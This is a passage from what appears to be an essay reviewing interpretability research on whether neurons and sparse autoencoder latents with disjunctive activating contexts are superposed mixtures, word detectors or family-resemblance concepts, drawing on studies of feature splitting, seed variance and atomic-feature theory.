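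Other latents were active across nearly all the prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of the 239 latents selected this way (counting a latent once for each task in which it appeared) had effects in a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the scores of different tokens. A latent could therefore serve a single function and still fail a test that compares only the final scores.

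### How far downstream to look

A defender of the use view can reply that we should describe the effect as an operation. The copying latents would then have the same effect in every context, helping the model repeat the right word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a blog review of the paper mentions a possible case of such an operation. An intervention that swapped in a synonym needed about the same strength in different languages, even though the resulting words would differ.

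But any feature can be described as having a single use if the description is loose enough. The neuron for citations and Korean text helps the model predict the next token in both, which is too general a use to make them one concept. Labellers face the same problem when they group contexts under a vague theme, though here the description has to cover effects. As with contexts, anyone who claims that a feature has a single use should name the operation in advance and check that it predicts how removing the feature changes the model's output on new inputs.

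Whether a feature looks like one concept also depends on where in the network we measure its effect. A neuron or latent always adds to the network's activations along one fixed direction, so its immediate effect differs between contexts only in size, and every feature looks like one concept if we measure too early. Many later layers then combine that effect with everything else in the context before it reaches the final scores, so almost no feature looks like one concept if we measure too late.

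A better test would compare the effects of removing the neuron across the proposed kinds of context, at several layers. For the cat and car neuron, we could check whether these effects differ more between cats and cars than between two random halves of the same images. If they do, the network uses the neuron differently for cats and cars. If the effects vary just as much within each kind, they give us no reason to split the neuron that way.

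Even this test would be hard to interpret for a concept like "game". A feature for games should make "checkmate" more likely in a passage about chess and "serve" more likely in one about tennis. It might also make "won" more likely in both, and "ball" more likely in passages about tennis and about a child throwing a ball at a wall. The effects in different contexts would then overlap, but no single effect would occur in all of them. The effects would themselves have a family resemblance, and we would again have to decide whether that was enough for one concept.

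## Do the activating contexts overlap, share a hidden trait, or have nothing in common?

A feature's activating contexts give some evidence about why it looks disjunctive, even before anyone measures its effects on the rest of the network. The feature may join unrelated concepts in superposition, or an SAE may have merged concepts that often occur together. The contexts may share a trait that nobody has noticed, or they may have only a family resemblance. These explanations predict different relations between the contexts:

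| Explanation | Groups of contexts | Contexts that link the groups | Trait common to all | When activity is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition of unrelated concepts | Separate | Rare | None | When the concept closest to the feature's direction is present |
| Mixing of concepts that occur together | Joined | Common | None | When several of the concepts are present |
| Hidden common trait | May look separate | Not needed | Yes | When the trait is strongest |
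| Family resemblance | A linked chain | Common | None | When many of the family's traits are present |

The first two explanations differ mainly in how many contexts link the groups. If two concepts occur independently, each in 5% of inputs, only 2.6% of the inputs with at least one of them have both. The figure was 60% in the earlier example of an SAE that merged two concepts because they often occurred together.

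The second and fourth are much harder to tell apart, because both predict overlapping contexts. Suppose an SAE latent points along the sum of four concepts, and its offset keeps it inactive unless at least two of them are present. Its activity would have the same formula, up to a scaling factor, as the activity of the neuron that detects any two of four traits. The same contexts would therefore activate both features, in the same order of strength. We would call the latent a mixture if the network treats the four concepts as separate, but we can't determine from its contexts whether the network does.

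Contexts with only one of the traits help a little, because they show whether any single trait is enough to activate the feature. But a feature that needs a combination of traits could be either a family resemblance concept or a mixture with a threshold.

### When the common trait is a word

Contexts can also look unrelated because the observer is comparing the wrong thing. For example, an observer who compares topics may not notice that a set of sentences about lenders and riversides all contain the word "bank".

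To measure how much a shared word matters, Ait Hou and Hwa picked two clearly different senses for each of 407 nouns and verbs in SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. They formed four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. For each pair, they compared the neurons' activations at the chosen words.

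In all nine models, sharing a word mattered more than sharing a meaning. In the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{same word and meaning} - \text{neither}}$$

They found that sharing a word and sharing a meaning have roughly additive effects on similarity. If sharing a word adds *w* and sharing a meaning adds *m*, then *R* = (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*). In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of the combined effect falls from about 87% to about 65%.

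The first figure is unsurprising, since two occurrences of "bank" enter the network as the same list of numbers. Those lists alone give an *R* of 0.71. The word still matters more than the meaning in the last layer, which is more interesting because the earlier layers could already have added information from the rest of the sentence. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same result in three of the models with sentences from Wikipedia, so it isn't peculiar to SemCor, whose texts date from the 1960s.

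These contexts do have a common trait, a shared word, which the usual reading misses. Mandelbaum expected a hidden trait to be something like a purpose, which isn't visible on the surface. The word is visible, but a labeller who wants to know what the passages are *about* overlooks it. A program that groups passages by topic would make the same mistake. It would put the passages about lenders in one group and those about riversides in another, as superposition predicts.

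It is less clear how many supposedly polysemantic neurons word detection explains. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores to their own sentences, about 57% of the activating pairs for the flagged neurons shared a word. But they had chosen those sentences because they contained ambiguous words. When they corrected the scores for word detection in GPT-2, they reclassified only about 10% of the flagged neurons on average across layers, though they call this a conservative estimate. A shared word also couldn't explain a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean.

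### Latent 5132

SAE latents have the same problem. Ait Hou and Hwa called a latent "sense-blind" if it responded to both senses of a word and its average activity on the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. They used this criterion to estimate that 18% to 36% of the latents active on these words blend the senses.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only about ten sentences per sense. With so few, a latent with no preference would exceed the limit by chance more than a quarter of the time, and some latents with a real preference would fall below it.

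One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is latent 5132 in an SAE for GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". But it was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "win", and it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it represents word form rather than a coherent concept.

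The label is evidently wrong, but the proposed explanation doesn't fit either, because "foot" and "church" share no word form. A latent that is active on nearly half of all inputs will often respond equally to two senses of a word, regardless of why it activates. It may track something grammatical, or the inputs that activate it may have nothing in common.

Evidence that a feature detects a word must show that it responds to that word and not to others. The GPT-2 neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa picked for responding to a particular word meet this condition, and most of them responded to the word regardless of its sense. They are therefore much better evidence for word detectors than latent 5132.

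### What happened when they removed neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the sense-blind neurons affect the model differently from neurons that prefer one sense. For 53 words, they took groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and replaced each neuron's activity with its average value. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with the first sense | Sentences with the second sense |
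|---|---|---|
| Prefer the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Prefer the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons that prefer the second sense clearly matter for that sense. The result for the first sense is weaker, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity more, and in the opposite direction.

Replacing the sense-blind neurons made little difference to the model's predictions for either sense. This fits the claim that they don't carry information about the sense, but it doesn't show that they carry information about the word. If the model relied on them to recognise the word, replacing them should have made its predictions worse for both senses. Ait Hou and Hwa also trained simple classifiers to identify the word from each group of neurons. These were about 85% accurate for every group, including the random one, so information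 about the word seems to be spread over the whole layer.

They then tried removing directions instead of neurons. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for its synonyms from the average for the word itself, to isolate the effect of the word form. They found the main directions along which these differences varied and removed them from the activations. In GPT-2, removing 20 of 3,072 directions reportedly reduced the gap between same-word and synonym pairs from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it.

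If this is right, information about word form occupies a small part of the activation space, and researchers could remove it before they look for superposition. But the reported numbers conflict. Ait Hou and Hwa also report that removing 20 directions raised the similarity of same-word pairs by 0.019 and lowered that of synonym pairs by 0.054, which would have widened the gap between them to about 0.19. Perhaps the signs of the two changes were swapped, since reversing them makes the figures agree. Until someone checks, this experiment should be treated as weak evidence.

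### Does each sense have its own latent?

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, its meanings differ, as with the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they found the SAE latent that was most active on the word. In a good SAE, this latent should be the same for both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and different if it isn't.

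This worked well in some cases. For the astronauts, the strongest latent promoted next tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". But for the teeth, the strongest latent promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", which have no obvious connection to teeth.

Minegishi and colleagues' example of "ball" is less convincing. In a sentence about a formal dance, the strongest latent promoted "oons", "istics", "oon" and "park". These tokens look more like endings for "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark", although Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering. The latent seems to help complete words that begin with "ball", so the common trait is again the spelling.

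Larger dictionaries did better on the test, up to about 64 latents per dimension of the network's activations. SAE designs intended to give better reconstructions with fewer active latents did worse than the plain ReLU version. We would roughly expect this if SAEs sometimes use fewer active latents by mixing concepts, although a failure on this test could have other causes.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that from about the sixth layer of GPT-2, the strongest latent was more likely to differ when the meaning differed. The same was true of SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. But they point out that latents chosen at random would also differ nearly every time. The attention SAEs did worse on a measure that also checks whether the same meaning gets the same latent, so some of their apparent success may come from the strongest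 latent changing even when the meaning doesn't.

These results are compatible with the many sense-blind latents in Ait Hou and Hwa's study, because the strongest latent can change with the meaning while many weaker ones stay the same. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the strongest latent may also be unrelated to the word's meaning. For a disjunctive feature, it is therefore safer to compare all the latents active on its contexts than only the strongest.

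### Shared neurons and degrees of activity

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured overlap between whole categories, such as parts of speech and news topics, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each category, they listed the 80 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 2B with the highest average activity. For four parts of speech, about 38% of the neurons on at least one list were on all four. When they used the latents of an SAE with a dictionary of about 16,000 instead of neurons, the share was about 18%.

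Neurons that are active on several categories of words, such as nouns and verbs, have been interpreted as polysemantic. But a neuron that is active on all the categories may detect something that all words have in common. Overlap is evidence of polysemanticity only if no broader concept covers the categories.

Fereidouni and colleagues give a different reason for caution, which is that a yes-or-no count ignores *how* active a neuron is. A neuron might be on two lists and yet be reliably more active for one category than for the other. They therefore scored how well each feature's activity separates *k* categories:

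$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H_{\text{all}} - H_{\text{within}}}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $H_{\text{all}}$ is the entropy (a measure of spread, in bits) of the feature's activity across all the categories, each given equal weight. $H_{\text{within}}$ is the average entropy within a category. The score is 0 if the activity has the same distribution in every category, and 1 if no level of activity occurs in more than one category.

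Squaring the score gives the share of uncertainty about the category that the feature's activity removes. The average score for parts of speech was 0.343 for neurons and 0.539 for the SAE latents. A neuron with the average score would remove about 12% of the uncertainty, and a latent with the average score would remove about 29%.

The SAE also scored higher on the other four datasets, but Fereidouni and colleagues go too far when they treat separability as a measure of monosemanticity. In the pentagon example, a neuron along one concept's direction activates at 1 for that concept and 0.31 for each of its neighbours. It would get a perfect separability score for that concept and one neighbour, even though it is in superposition. A neuron that detects English text would score 0 on English news about sport, business and science, although it represents one concept.

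A family resemblance feature could score well too. The neuron that responds to any two of four traits is always more active on chess than on juggling, so its activity separates them perfectly. We would expect graded activity from a family resemblance feature, but other kinds of features can show it too.

The score may also favour SAEs because they have many latents that seldom fire. Fereidouni and colleagues give a feature the maximum score if it is active for only one category, and a latent that fires very rarely could meet this condition by chance.

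### Finding a chain of resemblances

None of these measures tests for a chain, in which each context resembles some of the others. Existing tools group activating contexts, but mainly to find separate meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) converts the passages that activate a neuron into lists of numbers and finds dense groups among them. For one neuron in a Llama model, it treats the separate groups as evidence of polysemanticity. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) always forms five groups and treats very similar groups as a sign that the feature has one meaning.

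Amanpour and Ghojogh (2026), in *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm*, describe a method better suited to chains. Their illustration is a chain of items with overlapping traits, like the earlier table of four games. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find each item's nearest neighbours.
2. Calculate how similar each item is to those neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Link two neighbours if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold.
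4. Put two items in the same cluster if a path of links leads from one to the other.

Linking any two games that share a trait would put all four games in one cluster, even though tennis and patience are linked only through the other two.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the threshold. On a set of points that form two spirals, Amanpour and Ghojogh found many clusters with a threshold of 0.9, six with 0.7, and the correct two with 0.6. They tested the algorithm only on simple shapes like these, not on neural network features, where nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance.

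They also suggest choosing the threshold automatically, by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the highest total of two scores. One score penalises clusters that separate close neighbours, and the other penalises clusters that are very small or unequal in size. This wouldn't be a fair test for a disjunctive feature, because a single cluster that contains everything avoids both penalties and gets the maximum total of 2.

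Suppose a feature's contexts split cleanly into 70% recipes and 30% erotica. With the penalty settings that Amanpour and Ghojogh give as examples, the correct two clusters would score about 1.92. A threshold of zero links every context and scores 2, so the procedure would report one family. Two equal, well-separated clusters also score 2, which may be why the procedure works on the spirals.

### What a connected cluster would mean

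Even with a sensible threshold, a connected cluster isn't necessarily a family. Passages about poodles would also form one cluster because they resemble each other, but they all share an obvious trait. The researcher therefore has to check separately whether all the passages in a cluster have a trait in common.

Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, to organise the relations between concepts and neurons. We can also apply it to contexts and traits by listing the traits that all the contexts in a set share. The four games have no trait common to all of them, though most pairs share one. When the contexts come from two unrelated concepts in superposition, they also have no trait common to all of them, and almost no pair with one context from each concept shares a trait.

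Zhang and colleagues don't use the method to make this distinction. They regard a neuron as polysemantic or uninterpretable if its contexts are varied and lack "a coherent abstraction". If an abstraction must be a trait that every context shares, they are assuming that family resemblance concepts are not concepts.

A more practical problem is that a single context can join two clusters. A Korean academic paper with a list of references would link the citations to the Korean text. In the example of two independent concepts that each occur in 5% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 activating contexts would include about 26 that contain both. With enough text, the algorithm could therefore make superposition look like a family resemblance. A better test would measure how easily the cluster splits. If removing 5% of the contexts can divide it into two large pieces, it was probably two clusters with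 a few accidental links.

### What to control for

A test for chains would need to account for how often a feature fires. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have only about a one in ten chance of including either, so a researcher who tested the label "Socrates" on it would usually find no mistakes, because the latent would never fire. Latents that fire on nearly everything leave hardly any inactive contexts for comparison.

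Labels predict activations slightly less well for latents that account for more of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activity in an SAE and had a language model label each one. Another language model then used the label to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The difference was statistically clear across more than 600 SAEs, and it persisted when they compared latents that fire about equally often.

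Zhang and Wang take lower accuracy as a sign of polysemanticity. It could equally mean that the labeller missed a common trait or tried to give a single definition to a family resemblance concept. High accuracy would be ambiguous too, because a label of the form "A or B" might predict the order very well.

Their test uses passages with low, medium and high activity, and a test for chains should do the same. If a feature detects any two of four traits, its most active contexts have all four, so sampling only those contexts would make every trait look necessary. The less typical members, such as juggling and tossing a coin, would appear only at lower activity.

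Whether the contexts appear to overlap also depends on how similarity is measured. For a feature that detects the word "bank", a measure based on topic would separate contexts about lenders from those about riversides, while one based on spelling would group them together. Researchers could compare the contexts by topic, wording and grammar, then replace any word that many of them share and test the feature again. If the feature stops firing when "bank" is replaced with "lender" or "riverside", only the shared word linked the contexts.

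Researchers could also compare the network's activations in each context, which avoids relying on human ideas of similarity. But they would first have to remove the component along the feature's direction. All the activating contexts are high in that component by definition, so leaving it in would make them look more alike than they are.

Finally, the researcher needs cases with known answers. They could pool the activating contexts of two features that respond to unrelated things, such as Arabic script and recipes, and check that the algorithm keeps them apart. They could also run it on contexts for a single broad concept, such as dogs, and check that it doesn't split them by breed. If no threshold passes both checks, we can't learn anything by applying the algorithm to a feature whose contexts we don't already understand.

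## Do larger dictionaries break such features up?

When a latent's contexts don't show whether it is a mixture, an obvious next step is to train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations. The larger dictionary might, for example, replace a latent that fires on recipes and erotica with one latent for each. But a larger dictionary can also divide a latent that stood for a single concept, so the split alone wouldn't show that the original latent was a mixture.

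### Splitting "game" and splitting "blue"

Researchers call it feature splitting when narrower latents replace a broad one in this way. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an example from Bricken and colleagues in which one latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE instead had three latents, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This split gives us no reason to doubt that base64 is a good concept.

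The same goes for "game". A toy shop with little stock may have one shelf marked "games". If it gets more stock, it may have separate shelves for board games and card games. The original sign wasn't a mistake, and the staff still understand customers who ask for the games. If splitting were enough to make a concept a mixture, "dog" would be a mixture of breeds, which raises Smith's question again.

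A larger dictionary can represent a network less faithfully than a smaller one. Leask and colleagues imagine a network with directions for three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents represents a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. If the directions are at right angles and each concept has an activity of 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, and the latent for "blue" splits into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. This split happens even though everything that activated the old latent was blue and the network had a direction for blue.

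### No privileged size

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members can't be divided further. They tested whether SAEs of any particular size find such a set.

To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and was now counting it twice. Checking every combination would have taken too long, so they mostly classified latents by direction. For SAEs on GPT-2, a latent was novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

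Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel by this standard compared with an SAE half the size. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. So a narrow latent in a larger dictionary may not be a piece of a broader latent in the smaller one. Other latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". The dictionaries therefore don't form a tree in which each broad latent divides into its own parts.

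To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke a latent for rugby into entries for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. Given only the descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these lists leave out a lot.

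The lists also don't show that a latent is a mixture, because the properties in them apply together. Einstein was a scientist *and* famous *and* German, whereas a disjunctive latent fires on one thing *or* another. A latent's direction can be a sum of other directions even if the latent fires on just one person. These results are evidence against treating SAE latents as atoms, but they aren't evidence that latents are family resemblance concepts.

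Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so they leave open whether the features would stabilize at some much larger dictionary size.

### Another seed, another dictionary

SAEs can learn different latents even when they are the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights.

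They used an algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs in the way that maximized average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as a shared feature only if it appeared in both pairings with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while smaller SAEs on a small Pythia model shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

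Some unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, though shared features had better labels on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that finding features means finding "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories".

Two equally good dictionaries could divide a family differently, just as two "or" labels fitted the earlier table of four games. So if the parts a latent splits into change with the seed, the latent may have represented a family with no natural dividing line. This is weak evidence, though, because most latents in the Llama SAEs did not recur across seeds, and we have no reason to think that most of them came from families. Paulo and Belrose give a more ordinary explanation: the training loss has many local optima, and different seeds lead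 to different ones.

The type of SAE matters too. The lowest overlaps came from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each design relies on an assumption about how concepts are arranged and will miss concepts arranged otherwise. A ReLU latent can capture a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else, while a TopK SAE works only if concepts differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. Whether a latent splits may therefore depend on the SAE's design as well as its size. This is a good reason not to rely on one kind of SAE, though it favours neither atoms nor families.

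The 30% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart under another seed. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, while the unstable ones had little effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms. The unstable latents also lay in regions of activation space that recurred across seeds, even though their individual directions did not. For example, two SAEs may represent the same plane with different pairs of directions. When a disjunctive latent splits differently under each seed, it is therefore worth checking whether the parts *together* cover the same region each time.

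### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that SAEs vary but deny that this rules out a unique set of features. Their theory starts from one postulate. A model's representation of an input *x* is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

in which each $\mathbf{a}_i$ is a fixed direction, each $z_i(x)$ is zero or positive, and at most *K* of the *M* values are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough for the values to be recoverable from the sum. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic, or atoms.

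They prove that the atoms are the only efficient description if the inputs are varied enough. No other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than *K* active features. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries must use at least 2*K* of them on some inputs. A dictionary with the same *M* and *K* must have the same entries, perhaps in a different order. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published machine-checked proofs.

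The theorem does not apply to the nine combinations of colour and shape, which describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two. It assumes that every set of *K* atoms occurs together in endlessly varied proportions, but every blue square in the example contains blue and square in equal amounts. If some blue squares were bluer and others squarer, one direction for "blue square" could no longer fit them all.

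This is a strong assumption. Some concepts hardly ever occur together, and a poodle is always a dog, so some sets of atoms will never occur without certain others. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't imply that an atom is simple. It puts almost no limit on which inputs activate an atom, so an atom could be "game" or a concept with a disjunctive definition. We would know something about what the network's units are, but we would still have to find out whether the contexts that activate each unit share a trait.

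Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, connects the atoms to real SAEs, which are presumably too small to contain them all. It implies that a larger SAE should recover more atoms, starting with the most common, and keep those that smaller SAEs found. They explain why with a game in which you describe your daily life with a limited vocabulary. If you see a tree by a sidewalk every morning, you might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, you would then need two words, something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", so it is better to have "tree" and "sidewalk".

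More exactly, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the *m* most common. An SAE with *m* latents and a near-optimal loss recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. The proof assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents, and that no atom almost always accompanies another. The guarantee is also weak. If the *i*-th most common atom occurs in proportion to 1/*i*², the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of *m*. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

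### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so computers can search and compare texts.

The first prediction was that many features in a small SAE would persist in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by activity instead of direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

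The second was that SAEs trained on different texts should share features. One comparison was between datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that weren't. Across all the comparisons, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%.

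The third was that a large enough SAE should recover a broad parent concept as well as its narrower children. They tested this on three hierarchies with known answers (the first letters of words, places and biological species). At every level, one of the two largest SAEs recovered the concepts best on average.

These are good results for atoms, and much better than we would expect if larger SAEs simply divided activation space into smaller and smaller pieces. They are less helpful for deciding whether a given latent is a mixture, because a match again required a similarity of 0.7. Suppose a small SAE has a latent that points along an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles, and a larger SAE has a latent for only one of them. Their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.707, so they count as a match. An unequal mixture is even closer to one of its parts. A two-part mixture could therefore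 break up completely and still count as persistent. Matching by activity has the same problem for yes-or-no concepts that never occur together and that each occur in less than about 2% of inputs. Peng and colleagues also report results for other thresholds, and a stricter one is better here.

Another limit is that both models are embedding models. The layers of a text-generating model, where most of the disputed latents come from, may behave differently. Peng and colleagues call studying such models a natural next step.

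### How a parent can vanish and return

Peng and colleagues predict that a broad latent may disappear as the dictionary grows and then come back. In their example, every pet is either a dog or a cat, so a dog activates both the "pet" and "dog" atoms. The features an SAE learns depend on how many latents are available for the three atoms.

To put numbers on it, let the three directions be at right angles, give each atom a strength of 1, and make dogs and cats equally common:

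| Latents to spare | Their directions | Active at once | Error | Does one fire on every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + dog + cat | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | pet + dog, pet + cat | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | pet, dog, cat | 2 | 0 | yes |

In the second row, no latent fires on every pet, although "pet" is one of the atoms. Someone who saw the first latent split into these two might wrongly conclude that "pet" was only a mixture of dogs and cats.

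The third row is no more accurate than the second and uses twice as many active latents, so restoring the "pet" latent would not help an SAE in this simple case. It would help if the strengths varied and the SAE could have two latents active at once. For a dog with a "pet" strength of *s* and a "dog" strength of *t*, the combined latent leaves an error of (*s* − *t*)²/2, which separate latents would remove.

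Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the most relevant broad latent:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents fired in place of the broad one on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", much as in feature absorption. The largest dictionary also had latents for particular beginnings, but the broad latent fired alongside them.

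However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs have as many active latents as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few active latents. This fits the arithmetic for pets, and it means that a split in an SAE with few active latents is weak evidence about the network. Allowing more may have a drawback, because Paulo and Belrose found that it *reduced* the overlap between seeds. The two groups' SAEs were for different kinds of model, so the findings may not conflict.

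### The "transform" latent

One of Peng and colleagues' examples is a disjunctive latent in the 4,096-latent SAE for Gemini. It fired on mathematical transforms, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers, and the question of whether autobots are stronger than decepticons (both are robots in the Transformers films). Peng and colleagues describe this latent as polysemantic. They use the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and break the polysemantic latent down into five of them: the word "transform", change in general, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, and sequences of geometric transformations.

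If we treat these five as traits, the latent's contexts have a family resemblance in Wittgenstein's sense. The text about *The Metamorphosis* activates only the first two. The question about autobots activates only the third and, faintly, the fourth, so the two texts share none of the five. A definition of an electrical transformer activates the first four, so it shares traits with both texts. Breaking a latent into parts is therefore compatible with a family resemblance among its contexts, and in this case it is how we find one.

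Still, I doubt that many people would call this one concept. Some of the links are very faint, and the senses of "transformer" are related mainly through the history of the word, so it looks more like polysemy. The five parts don't fully explain the original latent either. The latent for change also fires on "how do i change my azure subscription?", but the original latent doesn't.

### Hierarchies, curves and penalties

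Three other studies from 2026 look at what the parts of a concept have to do with the whole.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what a good hierarchy of latents requires and measured how far SAEs trained on image data meet those criteria. For example, a latent for tennis should be active whenever the latent for tennis rackets is, and should usually be at least as active. They found a sensible basis for hierarchies, but absorption disrupted it, including a softer form in which the narrow latent only weakens the broad one. This gives some support to the atomic theory's prediction that a broad concept can survive alongside its parts, but it also shows that current SAEs often fail to represent both.

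We can't learn about families from the study, because it defines a concept as a label for things that "have something in common". One of its measures, the average similarity between the children of a parent, can give a family and a mixture the same score. Take the four games in the earlier table (AB, BC, CD and DA) and use their traits as coordinates. Four of the six pairs share one of their two traits, for a similarity of 0.5, and the other two pairs share none, so the average is one third. Now take a mixture of two copies of AB and two of CD, with no connection between the two kinds. Two pairs are identical and four have nothing in common, so the average is also one third.

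*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as years, colours and temperatures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape seems to affect those predictions.

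Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE represents such a curve with many overlapping latents, each active on a stretch of it, although a few latents active along its whole length could also represent it. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, firing once every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different seeds give different latents because the same curve can be covered equally well in many ways.

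When a feature represents a continuous quantity such as the year, a split tells us almost nothing. A larger dictionary might divide a latent for the 1980s at 1985, but that wouldn't make the 1980s two unrelated concepts. This is evidence against treating each latent as an atom, but it isn't quite evidence for family resemblance. Neighbouring years resemble each other more than distant ones, but all years are positions on one scale, which games don't have. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can also produce curves if the atoms tend to be active together in the right patterns. Their study recovers curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. So the existence of curves doesn't decide between the two accounts.

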